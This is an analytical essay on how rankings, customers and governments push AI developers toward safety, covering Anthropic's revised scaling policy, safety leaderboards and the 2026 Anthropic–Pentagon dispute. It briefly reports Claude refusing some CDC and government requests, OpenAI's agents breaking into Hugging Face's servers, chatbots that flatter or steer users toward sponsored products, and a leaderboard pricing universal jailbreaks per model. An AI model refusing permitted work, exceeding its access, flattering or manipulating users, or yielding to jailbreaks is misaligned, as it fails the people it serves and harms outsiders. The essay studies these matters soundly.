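Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because its Responsible Scaling Policy had contained the best-known promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the new version the policy's most significant update. Anthropic (2026) announced it on 24 February, saying it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that because the risk of catastrophe depends on several developers, strict safeguards at one company could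 be counterproductive if adopted regardless of what the others do.

This argument has some merit, because a conditional promise can be better than an unconditional one. Suppose both companies in the earlier game promise to be careful as long as the other is, and each can check. A careless company would then no longer get 4 points for exploiting a careful rival, because the rival would stop being careful too. Each company would be choosing between 3 points if both are careful and 1 if both are careless, so it would do better by being careful.

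The actual promises are much looser than that. There are more than two companies, so one careless developer could give all the others a reason to relax their safeguards. Each company also decides for itself whether its condition has been met, and no outsider can overrule it. Both companies' promises do include some checks. If OpenAI adjusts its requirements, it must admit this publicly, keep the overall risk of severe harm from rising, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's board and a separate trust must both approve any decision to go ahead in which a comparison with rivals plays a major part.

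By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all of this support is conditional on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on verifiable terms. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would start or end a pause.

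Russell, in a comment published with the Future of Life Institute's grades, says companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim is stronger than the companies' policies support, since OpenAI, for one, still promises to halt work on the most dangerous models until it has specified safeguards. But companies have lost trust. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some of them concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything.

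Yet the retreat did Anthropic little harm in the rankings. One of the institute's experts wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic still received a B- for its framework, the best grade of any company. The experts valued other things Anthropic had added, including an outside review about once a year of whether it follows its own procedures. Anthropic also promised reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. Meta's new framework dropped the promise to stop but promised more documentation, and Meta's overall grade rose in the same edition.

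### Signs of progress

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published frameworks, and the first four have expanded theirs to cover more risks or procedures. Google DeepMind added the risk that a model could manipulate people, and Meta added the risk of losing control of a model. The Future of Life Institute links this work to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, so it is weak evidence that rankings influence companies. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework that covers cyberattacks and manipulation, which its voluntary policy leaves out. Wan and colleagues note that manipulation, the risk Google added, is also named in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Disclosure laws seem to have given companies a list of topics they could not safely ignore.

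The fuller frameworks still leave companies a lot of discretion. Few of their limits are numerical, so outsiders cannot easily tell when a model has crossed one. OpenAI's leaders can override the internal group that advises them on safety. Google DeepMind does not name a person or body with clear authority to stop a release.

Anthropic's delay of its next training run is better evidence that a company will make a sacrifice. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November 2026, nine months after the company dropped its promise to pause. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into improving capabilities.

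The delay may have little effect on the danger. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) models it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The delay also can't be credited to a pledge, because Anthropic had just given up the one that might have required a pause. Amodei said the aim was to improve security and alignment, which means getting models to do what their developers intend. A wish to look responsible may have contributed, but there is no way to measure how much.

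The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It concerns AI in general, which the administration calls "Super Intelligence". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

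If they do so, the accord will fill a gap, because the Future of Life Institute found no provision for audits in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. A shared deadline also means that no company has to go first. However, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors should be in place. Until the auditors report, the accord is evidence only of what companies are willing to promise.

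Earlier pledges to the White House give some reason for caution. Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to protect their models against theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did this. Some may have had good security, but outsiders could not tell. The Transparency Index then included a question about these protections, and eight of the 13 companies it scored in 2025 disclose their measures. Wan and colleagues credit the index with some of these disclosures. Pledges seem to work better when someone regularly asks each company, by name, whether it has kept its word.

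### Objections to rankings

Critics can object that rankings reward disclosure more than safety. The Transparency Index is designed only to reward disclosure. A company can earn a point for saying that it does not know how much energy its training used, provided it names the supplier that does. The Future of Life Institute tries to assess more than disclosure, but it relies mainly on public information and concedes that it cannot verify what companies tell it. Its new indicator on safety incidents covers only those that became public, so a company that hides an accident could get a better grade than one that reports it.

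The best argument for rewarding disclosure, even though it isn't the same as safety, is that critics need information about what companies do. Graders can also use evidence that companies do not control, such as independent tests of their models' safeguards. Meta's whistleblowing policy looked reasonable on paper, but the institute's experts marked the company down because it had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. Graders can only penalise such conduct if someone outside the company learns of it, and much of what matters most, such as how well a developer guards its unreleased models, stays hidden.

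Graders also have their own views and potential conflicts of interest. One of the Future of Life Institute's indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company that sincerely thinks such a ban would be a mistake will lose marks for saying so. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire. Sneha Revanur, a member of the institute's panel, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. One of the Transparency Index's leaders helped write the European code of practice, and another member of its team took a job at Google after the scores were final.

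These interests are public, and both groups publish the evidence behind their scores, so a sceptical reader can regrade the companies. Opinions about superintelligence are also unlikely to explain the gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33, since Mistral has not published a safety framework. They could easily explain smaller gaps between companies with similar scores. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the panel disagreed.

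Companies may also tailor their work to whatever is graded. The Future of Life Institute publishes advice on how each company can raise its score "with relatively modest effort", although some of that advice, such as restoring a promise to pause, would require much more. In the Transparency Index, companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that left it to the researchers. IBM formatted almost every answer like the examples it had been given. Some of this is harmless, because information published to win points can still be useful. The danger is that a company improves its documents instead of its conduct, or moves staff from ungraded work to graded work.

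Graders can make polishing harder by changing the questions, as the Transparency Index did in 2025. But then a company whose score falls can blame the new questions, and outsiders find it harder to prove that the company got worse. A sensible compromise would be to keep a core of questions the same each year and replace the rest, though nine unchanged questions out of 100 are probably too few.

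## When customers pay for safety

A low ranking embarrasses a company, but it does more damage if customers read it and buy from someone else. Customers can push companies towards safety without any new law or campaign, but only if they can see the risk, bear it themselves, and can switch to another supplier. AI meets these conditions for some harms but falls far short of them for others.

### How well the AI market meets the conditions

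Economists call a product a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it, as with many car repairs. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI, where buyers rely on benchmarks, or standard tests of what a model can do, as a substitute for judging quality themselves. For safety, they often lack even such tests. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) on chatbots describes a lack of "independent, verifiable safety testing" for commercial products.

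The buyer of an AI model bears the risk of only some harms. A bank loses customers if its chatbot gives them bad advice, so it has a reason to pay for a more reliable model. But if a criminal uses the same model to plan a chemical attack, the bank is no worse off than anyone else. The bank may even prefer a model with weaker safeguards if that model refuses fewer harmless requests.

AI users do have alternatives to choose from. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and 43% used different ones for different tasks. Switching is still inconvenient for people with long conversation histories and saved preferences. The market is also concentrated, with ChatGPT the main assistant for 58% of users and Google's Gemini for 25%. And having a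 choice of assistants doesn't help if every frontier developer skips the same precaution.

### A model of one provider and its clients

Businesses that build products on someone else's AI model are a promising source of demand for safety, because they lose money when the model misbehaves. Tsoy analyses a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. The example is a group of travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot for customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, not the provider's. The companies then make their decisions in this order:

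1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over its fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and compete for customers.

An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b/n^β.

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how expensive the model's safety failures are, and *n* is the effective amount of safety data. The exponent β measures how quickly more data reduces the failures. The agency's own data counts in full towards *n*, but the provider's data is less suited to the agency's work, so Tsoy raises its amount to a power between 0 and 1. If that power is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples count as only 100 of the agency's.

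Suppose *b* is 0.2 and β is 0.5. With 100 effective examples, the safety part of the cost is 0.2 divided by the square root of 100, or 0.02. It halves to 0.01 with 400 examples and halves again to 0.005 with 1,600. The first 300 extra examples therefore save 0.01 on each unit sold, but the next 1,200 save only 0.005. At some point the agency will decide that more data isn't worth the price.

The access fee divides the gain from using the model. Each agency compares its profit with what it would earn without the model, and the provider compares its profit with what it would earn without that client. They settle on the fee that maximises

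(agency's gain)^(1 − φ) × (provider's gain)^φ,

where φ, between 0 and 1, is the provider's bargaining power. With a flat subscription fee, the provider simply gets the share φ of the total gain. This gives it a reason to care about safety even though it does not pay for accidents, because clients will pay more for a safer model.

The competing agencies invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profits. An agency that lowers its costs can take sales from its rivals, and it ignores their loss when deciding how much to invest. Tsoy's formulas imply that with five agencies, β at 0.5 and products that are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), each agency aims for about 76% more effective safety data than would maximise joint profits. This lowers the owners' profits, but the level that maximises profits and consumers' benefits together is higher still, at 84% above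 the joint-profit level. Even that figure leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, because Tsoy's main measure of welfare does not include it.

The provider, however, may invest too little in safety. Suppose an extra round of training would cost it $1 million and be worth $300,000 to each of five agencies. The provider and the agencies would together gain $500,000 after the cost of training. But with a flat fee and half of the bargaining power, the provider could raise its fees by only $750,000 in total, so it does not do the training. The agencies would be better off sharing the cost, but each negotiates alone. These negotiations take place after the provider has spent its money on safety, so it cannot use the cost to argue for a higher fee. Competition between the agencies can offset some of the underinvestment, because an agency facing strong competition will pay more for an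 advantage.

In Tsoy's analysis, a regulator can use audits to enforce a minimum level of safety, which raises investment if the minimum is above what companies would have chosen. Fines for accidents raise *b*. In the example, doubling *b* would make the agencies aim for about 59% more safety data, as would a subsidy that halved the price of their data. Fines and audits reduce profits, so very strict ones could lead clients to give up on AI or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies avoid that problem but cost public money. If the agencies are already adding their own safety data, a subsidy to the provider only lets the agencies collect less, and total safety stays the same.

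These results assume the regulator enforces its rules perfectly. More importantly, the model leaves out catastrophic risk. It covers accidents common enough for companies to learn from data how to prevent them, and small enough for a client to bear the cost. Market demand may well give a travel agency a better-behaved chatbot, but we can't conclude from the model that demand would make a provider guard against a disaster that ruins people who never bought its products.

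### What users would pay for

Most research on what individuals would pay concerns privacy, where the risk clearly falls on the user. In an experiment within her survey, Zou asked each person to choose six times between two imaginary subscription plans, or neither. The price and three features varied at random, so she could estimate each feature's value in dollars. To users, a promise that no human would read their conversations was worth $11.20 a month, answers without sponsored content were worth $6.46, and a promise not to train models on their conversations was worth $2.97.

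These choices were hypothetical, and users' actual behaviour shows less demand for privacy. More than 80% of the users said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% did not know whether their assistant's developer trained on what they typed. Those who did know took more steps to protect themselves, and knowledge predicted such steps better than concern did. Lack of information may therefore explain some of the low demand, but it may also be that people who care enough to act are the ones who look up the policy.

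People seem willing to pay for information they can trust. In an experiment with 610 participants, *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) asked for real-money bids on a label that would reveal whether an AI system had data security problems. The average bid was higher than the label's theoretical value. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents, found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to pay for a service at all, but not to pay a higher price.

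None of this shows that customers would pay to protect strangers, and what they want may sometimes make strangers less safe. Users in Zou's study would pay most to avoid human review, which is one way for developers to catch people who misuse their models. Users also dislike being refused, but a safe model has to refuse some requests.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured users' dislike of refusals in logs of real conversations. The same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers an almost identical one, partly by chance. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in each case, looking only at requests that an automated filter rated as at least slightly risky. Kireyev obtained precise estimates for 13 combinations of one model and one set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed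 no clear effect. Kireyev also cites a study by Pasch of about 50,000 votes in which users compared two models' answers. Models normally won 36% of the time, but only 8% when they refused on ethical grounds.

The logs come from older models, and the largest effect was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Newer models may refuse more tactfully. Some of the users who left had presumably asked for something harmful and were rightly refused, while others had made harmless requests. The company loses activity in both cases and can't tell from its sales figures which kind of user it lost.

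Businesses could be more demanding than individuals, since they have reputations to protect and staff who can read technical documents. One purchasing department can also choose for thousands of employees. In Zou's survey, only 28% of people using a paid version of Microsoft's Copilot paid for it themselves, and an employer or school paid for the rest. But good public surveys of what businesses would pay for safer AI seem to be scarce. The best indirect evidence that businesses care about safety is that developers selling mainly to them score high on transparency, though these developers may have fewer secrets to protect than the largest ones.

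### What restaurant grades changed

Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County are a famous example of information that changed what people bought. Inspectors had scored restaurants' hygiene for years, but the restaurants did not have to show customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. A month later the county voted to have restaurants display a letter grade in the window, starting in January 1998.

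In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie followed 13,544 of these restaurants through the change. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%. Cities within the county made display compulsory at different times, and scores improved almost as much where it was still optional. Owners there may have expected it to become compulsory soon, so this is only weak evidence that voluntary disclosure is enough.

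Scores can rise because kitchens get cleaner or because inspectors become more generous. To tell which had happened, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness and concluded that the cards had reduced them by 20%. This result, the study's best known, is now in serious doubt. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used records covering many more years. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the cards were introduced, and admissions were already falling as it faded. The original method showed the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

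Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained in a reply that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They acknowledged that the fall was pronounced only when compared with central and northern California, and was not statistically significant when compared with the rest of the south. They suggested that the cards might have improved restaurants in nearby counties too. That is possible, but the outbreak seems a simpler explanation.

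Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on revenue and scores. The study is therefore still good evidence that a clear grade can influence customers, but weaker evidence that the product became safer, because the hospital records were the main check on whether inspectors had simply become more lenient. Leniency is a real danger, since Ho's other research found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

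The way information reaches customers also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that after the review site Yelp posted hygiene scores for restaurants in San Francisco, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others. An alert that appeared only for the lowest-scoring restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to receive another.

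Before Los Angeles restaurants had hygiene grade cards, they depended on repeat customers, and only 25% met the standard for an A. Jin and Leslie wrote in the magazine Choices that hygiene tended to be worse in places with many tourists, who rarely come back. An AI company's customers come back every day, so they can learn about its small failures from experience, but not about catastrophes.

Warnings may work less well for chatbots than for restaurants, because a chatbot can keep influencing people who have read the warning. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose among products, a fifth of which were sponsored. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored products, 61.2% of participants picked one, compared with about 22% when they used ordinary search results. Labelling the sponsored products and telling participants beforehand that the chatbot would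 promote some products reduced the figure only to 55.5%.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment that recruited 2,800 people. Participants discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. A banner that warned them of this changed their opinion of the chatbot but not its effect on them. They had no better-graded chatbot to switch to, unlike diners who see a C grade in a restaurant's window and can eat elsewhere.

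### Safeguard rankings for buyers

Two rankings published in 2026 let buyers compare how well models resist misuse. In July, the research non-profit FAR.AI (2026) reported tests of four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It ran several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and similar attacks, using a toolkit that combines known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. The ranking shows how much an attacker with this toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

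| Model | Developer | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all areas, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

A price in dollars is as easy to understand as a hygiene grade in a restaurant window, and the differences are too large to be explained by scoring choices. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use, so no company can claim it is impossible to meet. Meeting the standard still costs more than retraining a facial analysis product on better photographs, since the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment. FAR.AI warns that passing does not certify a model as secure, because its testers did not try every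 attack and a skilled attacker could do better than the toolkit.

This ranking works poorly as a guide for shoppers because most of the danger is to other people. A company that switches from Grok to Claude is hardly any safer from a chemical attack, because the attacker can still use Grok. FAR.AI itself argues that the security of the whole system depends heavily on its weakest models. If customers who care about safety leave a weak model and attackers stay, its developer loses some revenue but the public is no better protected. A ranking could even help attackers choose a model, though they could find many of the weaknesses themselves, since the components of some successful jailbreaks came from public forums.

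Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a second ranking on 1 December, aimed more directly at buyers. The firm tests AI models independently, and its new Safety Index combines five sets of tests. Each model receives harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects. It scores points for refusing the harmful requests and answering the harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come top. The index deals with part of the problem that Kireyev measured, because buyers can look for a model that is cautious but still answers harmless requests.

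Artificial Analysis worked with Nvidia and Microsoft to develop an accompanying list of risks for businesses, with support from more than twenty other organisations. Their involvement suggests some commercial interest in safety, although several of them, such as AI21 Labs, develop models and so have a stake in how safety is measured. The first version of the list covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where much depends on context. These are among the risks that business customers are most likely to face.

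It is too early to know whether either ranking will affect sales. In a 2005 interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Phillip Leslie gave two reasons to doubt that restaurant-style grades would work everywhere. Customers in other markets may differ in what they want, so a single grade will mean less to them. That seems likely in AI, where a hospital and a games studio need different things from a model. Leslie also thought companies might tailor their conduct to the grade, as AI developers may already do with other rankings.

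### When the harm falls on someone else

Research on pollution shows that customers and investors may do little about harm to outsiders. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) studied American companies that broke environmental rules. According to Mirova, an investment firm that summarised the paper, it covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured each company's two-day share price change when the press first reported the case. The paper documented fines for 148 of the violations.

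News of a violation lowers a company's value partly because investors expect the company to pay fines, damages and clean-up costs. Any further fall reflects damage to its reputation, as when customers leave or suppliers ask for better terms. If a company loses $10 million in value and investors expect it to pay $10 million in legal costs, none of the loss comes from damage to its reputation. Karpoff and colleagues found that polluters lost about as much value as they paid in legal penalties, with little sign of any additional loss.

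Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed the result, and found the same pattern in more recent data. These are averages, so some polluters may have lost many customers. But a company deciding whether to cut corners would have had little reason to fear more than the legal penalty.

Companies that deceive their own investors fare much worse. *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, which used a similar method on firms that had published false accounts, put the loss of reputation at more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. The difference probably depends on who gets hurt. Lenders and investors need to trust a company's accounts, so they change how they deal with it once they know it has lied, whereas customers can go on buying paint from a factory that has poisoned a river somewhere else.

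An AI developer that leaks its customers' conversations, or sells them a model that gives their clients bad advice, has harmed the people who pay it and will probably lose business. But most of OpenAI's customers probably lost nothing when its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and the same would be true of many attacks by criminals using a poorly protected model. Customers will mostly respond to such harms when courts, regulators or insurers pass the costs on to them.

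Governments are a partial exception because they buy AI and are also responsible for protecting people who do not. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its minimum standard in public contracts. A developer would then have to protect non-customers to win a contract, provided the officials who sign it want the safeguards as much as the public does.

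## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government can also use its purchasing power to make a developer drop safety limits. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic remove two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused, the Pentagon punished it, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on 28 February. Many consumers seemed to reward Anthropic's restraint. That weekend many more people than usual deleted ChatGPT, and Claude became the top app in Apple's American App Store.

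### The contract and the two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) notes that the Pentagon had not previously treated these limits as a security risk. It had even given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

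In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. Anthropic also thought a promise to obey the law was not enough, because AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it.

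The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier whose limits might interrupt an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested officials call it in real time if they needed an exception. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. The worry had some basis, since in 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

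However, the two limits were only written terms. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it. It could have changed the next model before delivery, but the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before using it. Wanting fewer conditions is a good reason for any buyer to choose another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition, but it is a much weaker reason to stop other companies from buying Claude.

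### How a designation reduces sales

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, and in early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. This designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, for instance because an adversary might use the supplier's products to sabotage those systems.

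When a customer refuses to buy, the supplier loses only that customer's orders, but a designation also threatens sales to everyone who works for the military. A contractor has to keep Claude out of the systems that the designation covers, and may find it easier to drop Claude altogether than to use a different model for military work. Hegseth's broader order would have forced contractors to drop it. Customers with no military work may also hesitate to use Claude, because they do not know how far the government will go.

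More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Because Anthropic was suing over these losses, it had a reason to estimate them generously, but the government offered no evidence against its figures. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its share prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends.

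### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company brought two cases. It won the first and lost the second.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Judges | Rita Lin, alone | Three, who split two to one |
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on sensitive military systems | A 2018 law on supply chain security in government purchasing |
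| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon saw as essential |
| Did Anthropic have a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process and exceeded its powers under the 2010 law. She also blocked the ban on use by federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on business with contractors. She thought the fear of sabotage was a pretext, partly because of how officials acted around the time of the designation. Days before it, Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply the military on the grounds that it was essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

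The appeals court could uphold the Pentagon's label without believing that Anthropic would sabotage anything. It noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. At a hearing in May, Katsas had also worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But as Lin pointed out, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier on these grounds than any other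 AI model. If unpredictability and refusals are enough to justify the label, the Pentagon could exclude almost any developer whose models sometimes decline a request.

The two rulings can stand together because they concern different laws. Lin's order protects Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies and to contractors for work unrelated to the military. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin never required the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have restored the contract.

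Both cases may continue. The government had appealed against a temporary order that Lin issued in March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words describe different threats. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case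 Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

### How ChatGPT's users responded

American uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose by 295% on 28 February, to almost four times the previous day's number. This is the best-known figure from the consumer backlash, and it comes from Lee (2026), *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, an analysis by the market research firm Sensor Tower. Lee does not give the number of uninstalls for either day, so the percentage cannot be used to work out how many users OpenAI lost.

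Lee's other figures give a better sense of scale. Over the four days from 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous month. ChatGPT therefore had about eight extra days' worth of uninstalls, a noticeable loss but not a mass departure. People who deleted the app could also have kept their subscriptions and used ChatGPT in a browser.

ChatGPT's American downloads rose by 14% on the Friday, then fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, which left them about 6% below Thursday's level. Claude's downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, so they doubled in two days. On Monday 2 March, Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

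Downloads measure new users, however, and ChatGPT's existing mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. On that Monday Claude's daily users worldwide rose by 10% and ChatGPT's by 3%, so ChatGPT gained about 18 times as many users as Claude did. Some of the increase was presumably people returning to work after the weekend. In the United States, ChatGPT's daily users were down only 2% from the previous week, though visits to its website were down 17%.

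A boycott campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It began before the Pentagon deal, in response to political donations by OpenAI's president, so some of the people who left may have been objecting to the donations rather than the deal.

In early March OpenAI amended its agreement to add explicit wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. The backlash may well have contributed, although employees of OpenAI and other AI companies were also publicly objecting to the treatment of Anthropic. OpenAI kept the contract, so it gave up fairly little by making the change. Before the amendment, Amodei had dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a message to his staff.

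### Whether customers rewarded restraint

The timing is good evidence that the dispute affected downloads. Claude's downloads rose most sharply on the two days when Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's deal were in the news, while ChatGPT's fell as soon as OpenAI announced its deal. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775% on the Saturday, which suggests that users were angry, not just curious about a rival.

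But Claude was already growing quickly. It rose from 124th in the American App Store on 28 January to somewhere in the twenties by 22 February, two days before Hegseth's ultimatum. Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl earlier that month, its coding products were attracting attention, and it had recently made switching easier with a feature for importing memories from other assistants. Anthropic's stand on surveillance and weapons therefore does not explain all of Claude's rise. These other factors do not explain all of it either, because the final climb to first place probably took many more downloads than the earlier one.

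Publicity from the dispute may also have helped Anthropic, whatever people thought of its position. Google's Gemini had no part in the dispute, yet its American downloads rose by 9% over the same days, compared with a usual daily average of 2%. Some of Claude's new users may have wanted to protest against the Trump administration more than to reward a safety policy. Their choice would still have helped Anthropic, but another company could not expect the same reward for a less political precaution, such as three more months of testing.

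There is little evidence on whether the shift lasted. Lee's figures stop on 3 March, before most new users would have had to decide whether to renew a monthly subscription. Claude may have kept many of its new users, but in Zou's survey that June, most American users still had ChatGPT as their main assistant, and at most 17% had Claude.

### The money on each side

The original contract, worth at most $100 million a year, was a small part of the cost to Anthropic of refusing. *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, cites the prospectus as showing that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the contract would have been about 0.3% of its revenue. A year earlier, when Anthropic earned $1.16 billion in half a year, the share would have been about 4%. By 2026 the company could easily afford to lose the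 contract, but the designation put at least ten times as much at risk.

Consumers could hardly have made up for that. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, mainly businesses. Subscriptions, including business plans, brought in the remaining $3.2 billion. At $20 a month, Anthropic would have needed about 8.3 million new subscribers for a full year to replace a loss of $2 billion. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash* puts ChatGPT's worldwide mobile audience at 250.5 million people a day, which would make Claude's about 4.2 million. Anthropic would have needed roughly twice as many new subscribers as its app had daily users.

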